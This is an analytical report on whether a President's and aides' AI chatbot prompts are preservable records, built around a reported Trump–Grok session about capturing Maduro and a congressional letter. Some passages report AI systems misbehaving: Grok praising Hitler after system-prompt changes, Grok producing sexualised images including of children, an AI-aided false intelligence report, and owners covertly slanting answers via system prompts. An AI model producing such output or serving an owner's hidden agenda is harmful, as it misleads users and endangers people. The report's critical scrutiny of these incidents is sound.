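Bates avoided these rulings because the White House had rejected the Act altogether. The 1991 decision may prevent courts from reviewing a President who applies the Act badly, but in Bates's view, a President's claim that the records are private property is the kind of classification that courts can examine. The administration might therefore have been safer in court if it had accepted the Act and then kept poor records. For the same reason, the White House could weaken the case against it by withdrawing the opinion and adopting a better policy, even if little changed in practice.

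The rules are also harder to enforce against the President himself. Courts generally do not issue injunctions against a President's official acts, and Bates declined to issue one against Trump. The historians and American Oversight had also asked for an order making aides report any records that Trump destroyed, which Bates thought too intrusive. He reasoned instead that many of the President's records reach the staff, who must then preserve them. Staff can preserve a memo with Trump's notes in the margin, but not a chat that he reads on his own phone and shows to nobody.

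When someone unlawfully removes an agency's records, the Archivist can ask the Attorney General to act, or notify Congress if the head of the agency has not. Bates found no corresponding provision in the Presidential Records Act, so NARA cannot intervene in the same way over presidential records.

### NARA's guidance on AI, and why it does not settle the matter

NARA has rules for prompts, but only for agencies. It issued this guidance, AC 11.2026, on August 21, 2026. In the cover note, *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*, Fischer (2026) wrote that it addresses only requirements under the Federal Records Act. The guidance therefore governs a Treasury official who uses Grok, but not the President or the aides who advise him.

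The starting point in the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* is that using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record. What matters is what happens to the prompt or output afterwards. Agencies should consider whether they:

- used it in official business or relied on it for a decision;
- circulated it to others;
- brought it into the agency's systems or had control over it;
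- need to keep it for legal or business reasons.

A prompt is probably a record if an employee saves it in an agency system and then circulates it or uses it for an official purpose beyond personal convenience. It is probably not a record if the answer goes unused, as in NARA's example of an employee who asks a chatbot early questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never shares or uses the results. This holds even if the employee left the chat history on as a reminder.

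Even when a prompt qualifies as a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. Agencies can destroy a record that was used only to produce another record as soon as the second one exists. They can also destroy records they need for less than 180 days once they no longer need them. Agencies make these judgments themselves, case by case. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reported that the government's discount AI deals had more than 3.4 million users in May, so even a slight tendency not to keep records could lose a great many exchanges.

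Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published by Just Security, warn that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". NARA's guidance is open to that criticism because several of its examples depend on whether somebody saved the exchange in an agency system, so an official could avoid making a record by not saving it. But NARA also says that material can be a record when an agency ought to keep it, even if no existing policy covers it, and one of its tests is whether officials relied on the material in making decisions. That test could spare agencies from archiving trivial requests, such as fixing a comma, but reliance is hard to check after the exchange has gone.

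The guidance is a poor fit for the White House because the two laws define records differently. Under the Federal Records Act, information that an agency makes or receives is a record only if the agency preserves it or it is "appropriate for preservation". The Presidential Records Act has no preservation condition. Anything a President creates or receives in the course of official duties is a presidential record from the start, whether or not anyone thinks it worth keeping. Its value is considered later, at disposal, when the Archivist has a say.

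White House lawyers could still draw on the guidance. NARA says that information on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily "received" by an agency until someone downloads it or otherwise captures it for official use. The Presidential Records Act also uses the word "received", so a lawyer might argue that an answer a President only read on a screen was not necessarily received either. The argument would not cover the prompt, because the President created it.

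### Four cases

If the President typed "How would Venezuelans react if we removed Maduro?" into Grok, the prompt would be a presidential record, because it is electronic material that the President created while considering foreign policy. The answer would very probably be one too, since the President received it for the same purpose. Using a personal phone would not change that. Unlike looking something up in an encyclopaedia, typing a prompt leaves a written record, and its wording could show a historian what the President was considering. Section 2209 probably does not apply unless the President used an account that also carries messages to other people. The duty to keep the exchange is clear, but the means of enforcing it are weak. If the President used a personal phone, Warrington's guidance did not cover the exchange and no injunction bound the President.

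The answer is much less certain if Musk types the same question on his own phone at the President's spoken request. Musk left his government post in May 2025, so on a visit to the Oval Office in December he was neither White House staff nor an adviser within the EOP. He created the prompt, and a spoken request is not documentary material. The best argument for treating the prompt as a presidential record is that Musk was taking dictation, and a President should not be able to avoid the Act by having a guest type. That argument fits the Act's purpose better than its wording, which covers what the President and the President's own staff create or receive.

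Whether the answer must be kept then depends largely on what Musk did with it. If he sent a screenshot to Trump or an aide, they received it and must keep it. If he held up the phone for Trump to read, a lawyer could argue either way. If he only read it aloud, Trump probably received no document. The President's duty to document deliberations might still call for a note of the conversation, but under the 1991 *Armstrong* ruling a court would be unlikely to order anyone to write one. The full exchange might then exist only on Musk's phone and xAI's servers.

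When an aide drafts a speech with ChatGPT, the prompts and drafts are presidential records because the aide is employed to write for the President and giving speeches is one of the President's duties. This is true even if the aide rewrites every line, unless the speech is for a purely political campaign event. Warrington's guidance supports the same conclusion, and the injunction binds the aide. An agency speechwriter doing the same work could be free to delete the drafts once the final text existed, but the Presidential Records Act has no provision allowing that. The main risk is that an aide using a personal ChatGPT account may leave nothing on the White House network, and section 2209 probably does not require the aide to forward a copy.

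If the President asks a chatbot what to buy a grandchild for a birthday, the exchange is a personal record and he may delete it. A question about the side effects of his own medicine is harder to classify, because he may be asking as a patient but the answer could bear on his fitness for office. The Act requires the President to separate personal material from presidential material, as far as practicable, when he creates or receives it. In practice he would be classifying his own chats, and staff who never saw them could not correct him.

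## The reported Grok session and the letter's three reasons

Trump's reported question about Maduro may be a presidential record, depending partly on who typed it, but nobody has said publicly who did. Nearly everything known about the session comes from one passage in a TIME magazine profile, and a single unnamed official is the source for most of that passage.

### The Oval Office meeting

TIME published the profile, Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), on October 1, 2026. It covers Trump's second term as a whole and draws on a 75-minute interview in the Oval Office. The Grok story is a small part of it. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the Grok passage.

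In December 2025, about seven months after leaving the administration, Musk returned to the Oval Office for a secret meeting. An official who was there said that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and that he also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. The official said Grok's answer described Maduro as a repressive ruler whom most people disliked and predicted that many in Venezuela would celebrate if he fell.

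The official was in the room, so the account is better than hearsay, but it appeared some ten months after the meeting, and nobody has published a log of the chat. The Stochastic Parrot's *Time reports Trump spent hours consulting Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026), a machine-generated comparison of four outlets' coverage, found no independent confirmation in any of them. TIME attributed only Trump's opinion of the chatbot to more than one person, writing that "according to officials" he "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

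The wording of Grok's answer is therefore TIME's version of what one person remembered. In their letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, Raskin and Garcia put part of that wording in quotation marks as what Grok "advised", so a reader could easily mistake it for a transcript. They took it from a TechCrunch summary of TIME's article.

It is unclear whether Trump typed the questions, spoke them aloud or had Musk enter them. It is also unclear whether the account was his, Musk's or an aide's, and whether the product was the ordinary Grok app or the version that xAI sells to government.

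TIME's article carried no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange, according to Bot Mutiny. When the letter became public four weeks later, a White House official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." Kimmins (2026) quoted that statement in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* for The Daily Beast, which had also asked Musk for comment and did not report a reply. The official neither confirmed nor denied that the session took place. A denial would have been easy, so its absence slightly supports TIME's account. But the statement would be true even if the White House had kept no record of the Grok chat, provided the law did not require one.

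### From the meeting to the raid

The United States was already using force against Venezuela when Trump and Musk met. Trump had been ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats since September 2025, claiming they were smuggling drugs.

American forces attacked Venezuela and seized Maduro on January 3, 2026. Trump told a Fox News programme by phone that morning that the team had "rehearsed and practiced like nobody's ever seen", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Calls in for a Live Interview on Fox and Friends* (2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters the same day that the operation followed months of planning and rehearsal. The planning would therefore have begun before Trump's session with Grok.

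Trump must already have had Maduro's capture in mind when he asked how Venezuelans would react to it. According to the official, Grok predicted how people would feel afterwards but did not suggest the operation. There is no report that it recommended going ahead.

The chatbot could still have influenced the decision. Planners can prepare an operation for months before a President decides whether to launch it, and a confident forecast of cheering crowds may have made the order easier to give. But Trump could also listen to generals, intelligence agencies and advisers, and nobody has published evidence of how much weight he gave to any of them. AFP correctly reported in The Korea Times that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

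Some press coverage went further. TechCrunch's headline, which the letter cites, said Grok "reportedly" encouraged Trump to capture Maduro. The Daily Beast's headline, *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, omitted "reportedly". Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) phrased the claim as a question.

Trump's high opinion of Grok is weak evidence that Grok influenced the raid, because he seems to have formed that opinion after seeing the celebrations. His opinion could matter more for what he did next. The Daily Beast argued that success in Venezuela emboldened Trump to go to war with Iran, but it did not report that he had asked Grok about Iran.

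The prediction that "many" Venezuelans would "likely" celebrate was also a weak test of Grok, because Maduro was unpopular and Venezuela had a large exile population. Raskin and Garcia mention celebrations by exiles in the United States, whereas TIME wrote more broadly of celebrations in the streets. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026) describes AI-generated images of the capture and misleading videos of Venezuelans celebrating, which spread widely on social media. Trump and Musk were among the public figures who shared misleading material about the capture, and The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk falls for fake video of Venezuelans celebrating* reported that Musk had shared a fake celebration.

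There is no report that Trump asked Grok the harder question of what would happen after the crowds went home. The Daily Beast noted that, by October 2026, Venezuelans had still not had free and fair elections.

According to Fox Charleston's *The U.S. military reportedly used Anthropic’s AI tool Claude*, the military used a different vendor's system, Claude, in the raid itself. If that is right, AI may well have played a part in Maduro's capture independently of Trump's conversation with Grok.

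### Error-prone advice in place of Congress

Raskin and Garcia called the episode "deeply troubling" for three reasons. They first complained that Trump had "consulted Grok—but not Congress" before sending troops to Venezuela. In their view, he had bypassed Congress's power to declare war and brought a "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" technology into foreign policy.

This combines two independent complaints. If Trump needed Congress's approval for the attack, he needed it whether or not he had consulted Grok. Unreliable advice from chatbots would be a problem even for an operation that Congress had approved. Grok's involvement makes the constitutional complaint more embarrassing for Trump but no stronger in law.

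The letter's wording also becomes more certain. Raskin and Garcia open by asking whether Trump has "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok, and they include the word "reportedly" in their summary of the press accounts. A few lines later, they tell Trump as fact that he consulted Grok on the deployment.

Their first example of an AI error came from CNN. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, recounts that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned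 operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeats CNN's description of the report as "entirely false" and as having "almost started a war".

CNN attributed the story to four anonymous sources, while Raskin and Garcia presented it as established fact. They also said that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to an analyst who prepared the report with AI's help. Both accounts may be true, since the analyst may have accepted the chatbot's mistake. The difference still affects the remedy, because the military could address an analyst's carelessness through training and review, but a model that regularly misidentifies cargo may be unfit for the job.

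The ship is still the better of the letter's two examples. A mistaken AI answer apparently got into an intelligence report and started a military operation, and someone caught the error only because other people were checking. A President who asks a chatbot directly may have nobody checking the answer. The case shows what can go wrong with AI in intelligence work, but it is little evidence about Grok, which is not known to have been involved in the incident CNN reported.

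Raskin and Garcia's other example, a US strike on an Iranian elementary school, was far more serious. They cited a Bloomberg investigation by Ben Bartenstein and Krishna Karra into the strike, published on the same day as CNN's story. They said the strike killed at least 123 children, and wrote that "recent reports" blamed it partly on the military's "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology". AFP called this an allegation.

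The letter is careful enough at this point, but near its end it replaces "technology" with a chatbot. Raskin and Garcia write that the public is entitled to know if the military killed schoolchildren because of "faulty advice" from a chatbot. The sentence is conditional, so it is not false, but it encourages readers to picture an officer asking a chatbot where to bomb. Military targeting software can use AI to sort through surveillance data and suggest targets, and overrelying on it could mean something different, such as failing to check whether an old military building had become a school.

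AFP noted that neither episode established a role for Grok. But there was public evidence that Grok was used in military targeting, which the letter's first reason doesn't mention. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report from June 2026, describes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley said Grok was already in use within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, which had originally run on Claude. Maven's software had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American attack on Iran.

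Stanley's statement has two limits as evidence about the school. The government submitted the statement to defend the gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, so it had a reason to stress the military's need for Grok. Stanley also did not say when Grok was deployed. The Stochastic Parrot, summarising a report by Middle East Eye, notes that the statement cannot show whether the 96 hours included a strike on February 28 that killed 156 civilians, apparently the attack on the school. Grok may have been part of the targeting system by then, or Claude may still have been running it. Even if Grok was in place, evidence would still be needed that it contributed to the error.

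A less dramatic example would have served the lawmakers better. Just after the raid on Caracas, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity, two of the products that the letter names, denying that it had happened. Perplexity replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting". A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date and may rely on that text unless it searches for newer information. Trump already knew about Maduro's capture, but a President who asked about a coup in another country that morning could have received an equally confident and outdated answer.

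### Insecure use

Raskin and Garcia next argued that "the unsecured use of AI chatbots by you and your closest advisors" exposed the country to acute security risks. Nobody has shown that the use was unsecured, because the device and account involved are unknown. The letter's claim also covers Trump's closest advisers, but TIME's story was about Trump and reported nothing about them putting official questions to chatbots, though some may well do so.

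Raskin and Garcia support the claim mainly with evidence of other kinds of carelessness. They write that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used "unsecured channels" to tell his wife, brother and personal lawyer about impending military strikes. Their source is an April 2025 New York Times story by Greg Jaffe and colleagues about a group chat on the messaging app Signal. The headline described Hegseth as "said to have shared" the details, but Raskin and Garcia left out the "said to".

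Hegseth's messages are some evidence of the administration's habits, but not direct evidence about its use of chatbots. If officials were willing to discuss strikes on an app that the government had not approved for the purpose, they might well be willing to discuss them with Grok. Signal encrypts messages so that the company running it cannot read them, but a chatbot company's computers have to process a question to answer it, so Grok's vendor would also receive the text.

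Raskin and Garcia next wrote in the letter that a soldier "used" classified information to bet on Maduro's removal on Polymarket, a website where people wager on future events. Their source is a Justice Department press release of April 23, 2026, announcing criminal charges, but they did not mention that this was an accusation. They also criticised the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the regulator, for letting Americans bet on military invasions.

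If the charge in that case is true, the leak came from a person with legitimate access to secrets, not from a chatbot, and better controls on AI would not have stopped it. But the case does show that advance knowledge of the raid was worth money. Trump's question to Grok, if he asked it as reported, contained such knowledge. Even without quoting a classified document, it would have shown anyone who saw it and understood who had written it that the President was thinking about capturing a foreign leader, a few weeks before he did it.

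The lawmakers were particularly worried about Musk because of his business in China, which they described as one of Maduro's closest allies. They cited a Newsweek report that his car company, Tesla, took in $4.7 billion in China from April through June 2026, about 17 percent of its revenue for that quarter. According to the same report, China accounted for more than half of Tesla's vehicle deliveries in 2025.

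These figures show that the Chinese government could put pressure on Musk, but they are not evidence that it did or that Musk or xAI passed anything on, and Raskin and Garcia did not claim to have such evidence. Musk was also at the meeting. If he stayed for the questions, he heard Trump ask about Maduro, regardless of how secure the computer running Grok was. His ties to China are therefore a stronger reason to be careful about discussing a secret operation in front of him than to worry about the chatbot, although a stored chat could also reach xAI employees and others who were not in the room.

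The security argument is still the most practical of the three. A President could give away a secret just by asking Grok a question, even if the answer was correct and influenced nobody.

### Manipulation by a chatbot's owner

The third reason concerned "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties". Raskin and Garcia argued that a chatbot's designers can shape its answers to suit their own commercial, political or personal agendas.

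A company can do this through training, by choosing what text a model learns from and which answers to reward. It can also change the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question. This is quick because it does not require retraining the model. A new line can affect every conversation as soon as the company adds it, and users do not normally see it.

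This part of the letter omits Grok's clearest case of political steering. In February 2025 the chatbot briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump "spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Three months later Grok's outputs included Holocaust denial, and it kept raising the myth of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed that on "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and then published the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

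If xAI's explanations are true, Musk ordered neither change, and an employee acting alone could alter what Grok told everyone, including a President. Such an employee would fit the lawmakers' phrase about unknown third parties much better than Musk does, since Trump knew who owned Grok.

Raskin and Garcia focused on July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler. They wrote that Musk had "tweaked Grok's algorithm" because he disliked its factual answers and wanted to stop "politically correct" ones, and that the antisemitic posts came "as a result". This explanation is plausible. An expert told NPR, less firmly, that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

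They also offered Grok's own explanation as evidence, quoting an output saying that "Elon's recent tweaks" had turned down its "woke filters". This is a mistake, and an odd one in a letter that calls Grok error-prone. A chatbot usually has no reliable way to inspect how its makers have changed it, and it can produce a convincing explanation by repeating what people are saying online. The same expert told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their own system prompts and are still predicting the next word.

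The July episode supports a narrower conclusion than the lawmakers drew. An owner who adjusts a chatbot for political reasons can change its answers a great deal, but may not get the change he wanted. Musk presumably did not intend Grok to praise Hitler. Such crude interference is also easy to notice. A slight bias in how Grok described a foreign leader or one of Musk's business competitors would be harder to spot and more useful to an owner.

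The letter's remaining evidence concerns sexual images. It cites a report by Faiz Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had told Grok's engineers to embrace making sexualised material. Users then asked Grok to "nudify" real photographs of women and children. Raskin and Garcia wrote that Grok generated millions of sexualised images in 11 days, including an estimated 23,000 depicting children. Those figures match an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images, so they are approximate. The letter also mentions a Wyoming man who used Grok to make and share thousands of sexually explicit images of his 11-year-old stepdaughter.

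Musk publicly put the responsibility on users, posting that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", The Daily Beast reported. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X. The European Union opened its own on January 26, 2026, and French prosecutors raided X's offices on February 3 and summoned Musk for questioning, according to Associated Press reports carried by PBS.

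The images are strong evidence that xAI released a product without adequate safeguards, and perhaps that Musk wanted it that way, but they are weak evidence about policy advice. Grok gave users the images they asked for, whereas manipulation would mean answering an honest question in a way that serves somebody else. Raskin and Garcia's phrase "Hitler-friendly chatbot with a predilection for child pornography" describes Grok's worst known outputs, and neither kind resembles the answer that Trump reportedly received. Many people thought Maduro was repressive and unpopular, and no one has shown that xAI altered Grok's answer to please or persuade the President.

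A lobbyist, a donor or Musk himself could also slant advice to a President without any software. The main difference with a chatbot is that its answers can look neutral, so a President who discounts what Musk says about a competitor may not think to discount Grok's answers.

To find out whether an answer had been slanted, an investigator would need the exact question, the full answer, the date and the version of Grok. A saved chat would supply the question, answer and date. The investigator could then compare that day's system prompt with earlier ones, and test the same version with the same question under different instructions, repeating each test because a chatbot's answers may vary. Only xAI is likely to have the old system prompts and model versions, so the White House might be unable to settle the matter by itself even if it had saved the whole conversation.

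## What the letter of October 28 asked for

Raskin and Garcia asked Trump a question, told him what they believed the law required, and requested a briefing, but they did not ask him to hand over a saved chat.

### The question and the notice

The letter, which House Judiciary Committee Democrats posted, asks in its first sentence whether Trump had been seeking Grok's advice to help him carry out his official duties. A yes would have been the first on-the-record confirmation of TIME's story. But the question covered only advice for his official duties, so Trump could have said no without thinking that he was lying if he regarded the December session as an evening's entertainment with Musk.

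The lawmakers next gave notice that, "if so," the prompts and outputs are the property of the United States and "legally must be preserved for posterity". The same sentence also covers Trump's staff and other companies' chatbots, so the lawmakers can't have meant the notice to depend on Trump having consulted Grok, as "if so" literally implies. The slip has no legal effect because the letter itself creates no duty.

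The notice covers prompts that Trump, his staff or advisers in the EOP "have submitted" in the course of official or ceremonial duties, and the answers to those prompts. Raskin and Garcia took the phrase about duties, which excludes private and campaign chats, almost word for word from the Act. The notice gives no start date, so it reaches back to the beginning of Trump's term.

The letter's notice to Trump to keep chats does not cover the Defense Department, whose records fall under the Federal Records Act. The letter's two examples of military AI error, the Chinese ship and the Iranian school, therefore both involve people whose chats the notice does not cover. It does not cover Musk either, so it may also miss the question about Maduro if Musk typed it.

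News reports differ on which chatbots the notice covers. Kimmins and Cortellessa mention Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, and AFP's report in The Korea Times adds Gemini. The letter also names Perplexity, and it introduces all five with "including, but not limited to". That wording was sensible because an aide could easily use a chatbot not on the list.

### The dates

The letter is dated Wednesday, October 28. Politico obtained it first, according to AFP, and Kimmins was quoting from it by 8:31 the next morning. The Oversight Committee's Democrats issued their press release later on October 29. Wilkinson says in FedScoop that the lawmakers sent the letter that Thursday, so they may have dated it a day before sending it. Cortellessa wrongly states that they unveiled it on October 30.

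They wanted the briefing by 5 p.m. on November 11, two weeks after the date on the letter. The deadline fell on Veterans Day, a federal holiday, eight days after the midterm elections. Wilkinson reports that they chose it to give their committees time to take legislative and remedial action. This reason is not very convincing, because Republicans controlled both committees and the outgoing Congress had less than eight weeks left after November 11. The date made more sense as preparation for the next Congress, because by then the White House would probably know whether the two of them would become chairs.

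### What the briefing was to cover

In their press release, House Oversight Committee Democrats described the subject as Trump's use of chatbots and the White House's policies on "the preservation, security and monitoring" of prompts and responses. FedScoop and AFP gave more detail, and Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) added a few points that neither had mentioned. Together, the reports describe nine topics. Rohan Paul, who posts about AI on X, counted ten "briefing demands" in a post that Tech Times UK quoted, but the press release, FedScoop and AFP give no number. The lawmakers could have listed one of the nine topics as two items, so Paul may have been right.

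### Trump's own use, and the records of it

The lawmakers asked about the President's use of AI, including whether he had consulted Grok in the presence of people outside the government, such as Musk. To answer usefully, the White House would need to start with the December meeting and say who was in the room, who entered the questions, and whose device and account they used. Those facts would settle much of the doubt about whether the chat is a presidential record, and would show which outsiders knew that Trump was thinking about Maduro's capture. The White House would also need to say whether this was a single occasion, since consulting Grok every week would be much more worrying than trying it once to please its owner.

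On retention, another general assurance like the one the White House gave in the spring, that it would keep important records, would be of little use. Raskin and Garcia would have needed the practical details:

- whether the written policy mentions chatbots at all;
- whether staff save the whole exchange or only a summary of it;
- whether anyone collects chats from the President's own devices;
- whether a copy of the December session still exists, and where.

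In April, Schiff (2026) and other senators had made a more direct request, asking the White House to confirm by May 8 that it would continue to obey the Presidential Records Act. The later injunction did not bind Trump himself, so it would still have been worth asking for that assurance about his own chats.

Wilkinson describes the next topic as "systems deployed for non-compliance detection", meaning the ways the White House would find out that someone had broken its rules. An aide might use a personal ChatGPT account for official work, for example, or delete a chat afterwards. Software on an office computer can block a chatbot's website or log visits to it, but it can't detect what the aide does on a private phone over a mobile network. A good answer would include which devices the White House monitors, how many breaches it has found and what it did about them. If it monitors only office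 computers, a report of no breaches would be little evidence that staff had followed the rules.

### Contracts and training

The most basic question about vendor agreements is whether the White House has any. If it does, the useful details are which office signed each one, when, and for which product, as well as how long the agreement lets the vendor keep prompts and who may read them. An ordinary Grok account may be covered only by the terms that any customer accepts.

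A letter on government AI posted by the office of Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether vendors would charge for actual usage or for a fixed number of seats, and whether any had offered a free trial. The question about free trials reflected a concern that GSA could become dependent on one vendor's product. The same questions would also help an investigator at the White House. Bills based on usage would show roughly how much the staff relied on a chatbot, even if nobody had kept the chats. A fixed fee would show only how many people could use it, and a free trial might leave no payment record.

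Tech Times UK reports that the lawmakers also asked whether companies could use government inputs to train their models. If the answer is no, it would need a date and a scope, because the promise might cover only accounts that the White House pays for, or only prompts sent after a contract was signed. The White House should also be able to say whether any vendor has already trained on its prompts, because a company can delete a stored chat much more easily than it can remove what a model has learned from one.

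### Secrets, security and outside access

According to AFP, the lawmakers wanted details of the restrictions on submitting classified information. The White House presumably forbids staff to paste secret documents into a public chatbot. A harder case is a question that carries no classification marking but reveals a plan, as Trump's reported question about Maduro did. A useful answer would explain whether the rules cover such questions, which systems, if any, staff may use for secret work, and what happens when the President is the user. Presidents have broad authority over what is classified, so rules written for aides may not restrain Trump in the same way.

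Cybersecurity is a separate matter, because even a harmless chat can be stolen. To assess it, the lawmakers would need to know exactly which product people were using. Grok had no FedRAMP authorisation in October 2026, so the White House would have to say whether it had done its own security review. It could also explain how users sign in, whether accounts require a second proof of identity, and what would happen if somebody lost a phone with months of chats on it.

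Another question is who else can read the exchanges. AFP refers to outside companies and third parties, and Paul's post mentions "vendors, subcontractors or outside parties". A vendor may rent its computers from another company or hire contractors to review chats, so several firms could handle the White House's prompts even if it has an agreement with only one. The answer should distinguish between people who can open a White House chat and people who have opened one. A contract can show who has access, but finding out who has used it requires the vendor's access logs, which the White House might have to request.

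Finally, the lawmakers asked about any past incidents involving AI chatbots that had raised concerns. This could cover a leak, a lost log or a false answer that ended up in a briefing paper. A useful reply would give the date of each incident, what went wrong, who found out and what changed afterwards. It would also have to say whether staff are supposed to report incidents, because if they aren't, the White House could honestly report none even if several had occurred.

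Wilkinson says that the lawmakers asked to meet "a White House representative", but one official probably could not have answered all their questions fully. A lawyer from the White House counsel's office could explain the retention policy but probably not the network monitoring, and neither the lawyer nor a technician may know what Trump does on his own phone.

### What they did not ask for

The letter tells Trump to keep the prompts and outputs, but no published account of it mentions a request for transcripts, copies of contracts or written answers. The White House could have covered every topic in the briefing without showing the lawmakers any of Grok's output, leaving them no way to check TIME's version of it. Some coverage made the request sound bigger than it was. Kimmins wrote that the Democrats "want" the prompts, and AFP's story ran under a headline with the words "Democrats want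 the receipts".

Raskin and Garcia may have asked for less than in their October 2025 document request because they did not yet know which chatbots people used or whether anybody saved the chats. A good document request is hard to draft without that information, which a briefing could have provided. Asking for the President's conversations would also have invited an immediate claim of executive privilege. But they could still have asked for the retention policy and the vendor contracts, which are much less sensitive than the chats.

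As far as is publicly known, they also wrote only to Trump, and not to xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Perplexity, about White House chats. Other Democrats had gone directly to the companies that year. Foushee and Thompson, two House Democrats concerned about chatbots and gun violence, asked AI developers for a staff-level briefing and for written answers to numbered questions by June 18, 2026. The companies were free to refuse, as the White House was, but written questions at least make it obvious which ones a company has skipped.

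Leaving out the vendors was probably a mistake. If Trump used someone else's account, the vendor might hold the only full copy of the chat, and a notice addressed to the President doesn't instruct a company to stop deleting old conversations. The lawmakers could have sent each of the five companies a short letter with almost no effort. It would not have been binding, but it would have put the companies on notice too.

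### Behind closed doors

A closed-door briefing excludes the press and the public, but it isn't necessarily classified. If officials want to discuss classified information, they need a secure room, and any congressional staff who attend need security clearances. Members of Congress do not need to apply for clearances.

There are good reasons for holding this briefing in private. Describing the gaps in the White House's defences at a public hearing would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. Vendors may also object to having their prices and security arrangements published. In private, officials can discuss these things, and members can follow up on vague answers. The White House might also be more willing to talk about a President's habits if it did not have to hand over documents or concede that Congress had a right to them.

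The drawback of a private briefing is that there is usually no public transcript. The public would have to rely on what the participants chose to say afterwards, and Democrats and the White House might give very different accounts of the same meeting. That fits awkwardly with the letter, which repeatedly states that Americans "have a right to know". One of those passages, quoted in the Democrats' press release, states that this right would apply if an "unelected oligarch" were influencing policy through "his AI-generated alter ego". A private briefing would have informed two members of Congress and perhaps some colleagues and staff, who would then have had to decide how much to tell everyone else.

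A private briefing would also have made it harder to hold officials to what they said. Lying to Congress can be a crime even when the speaker is not under oath, but in oversight matters the false statements law covers only investigations or reviews conducted under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. Two ranking members acting without their chairs might not meet that test, so an official who misled them in private would have run little legal risk.

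## How an AI company could gain access to White House prompts

Anyone who uses an ordinary chatbot sends their prompts to the AI company's computers, so the company can get White House prompts without breaking into any White House system. How long the prompts stay there and who may read them dep

mainly on the type of account. Nobody has said publicly which type Trump or Musk used in December 2025, so the vendors' terms show only what xAI could have received from that session.

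Grok's owner has changed its legal name since then. Its consumer terms used the name X.AI LLC in April 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI) in the version of October 27, the day before Raskin and Garcia's letter. Both versions treat prompts much as a company help page from May 2025 does, so the rules in December 2025 were probably similar. xAI also revised its terms in early November 2025, but *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* (Zhu, 2025) describes changes to users' legal rights, not to the handling of chats.

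### From the phone to the vendor's servers

The first copy of a prompt is on the device. Users can read their past conversations in the app or on the Grok website, according to xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025). Anyone who has the unlocked phone or is signed in to the same account elsewhere can read them too. Spyware could copy a prompt before the app sent it. If an aide registers with a work email address, xAI may link the account to the employer's business subscription, and the employer's administrator can then monitor it.

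Encryption protects the text on its way to xAI. The mobile carrier or the White House network can usually tell that a phone is contacting Grok, and when, but not what the user typed. That protection ends at xAI's servers, which must decrypt the text for the model to process it.

Grok can search the web while it writes an answer, and a question about public opinion in Venezuela might well trigger a search. An outside search company could then receive a few words of the question, though probably not the name of the person asking.

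xAI also uses contractors. xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), dated December 20, 2024, let it share personal information with firms that provided hosting, support and safety monitoring. It could also share information with "related companies" for a long list of purposes, including research and development. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes a similar list of recipients from another version of the policy, in a passage about users' ratings of answers. A firm that rents out servers may never look at a customer's chats, but some of its administrators may be able to.

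When people use a model through a third party's website, the site's operator may also be able to read their prompts. For example, the DOGE staffer who hosted the Grok-2 assistant on an outside website could have kept a log of colleagues' questions, and a promise from xAI to delete data would not have covered that log.

### What happens to a consumer chat

xAI stores more than the words. Under the 2024 privacy policy it also collected the account holder's name and contact details, the date and time, the type of device and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. From the IP address it inferred the user's city.

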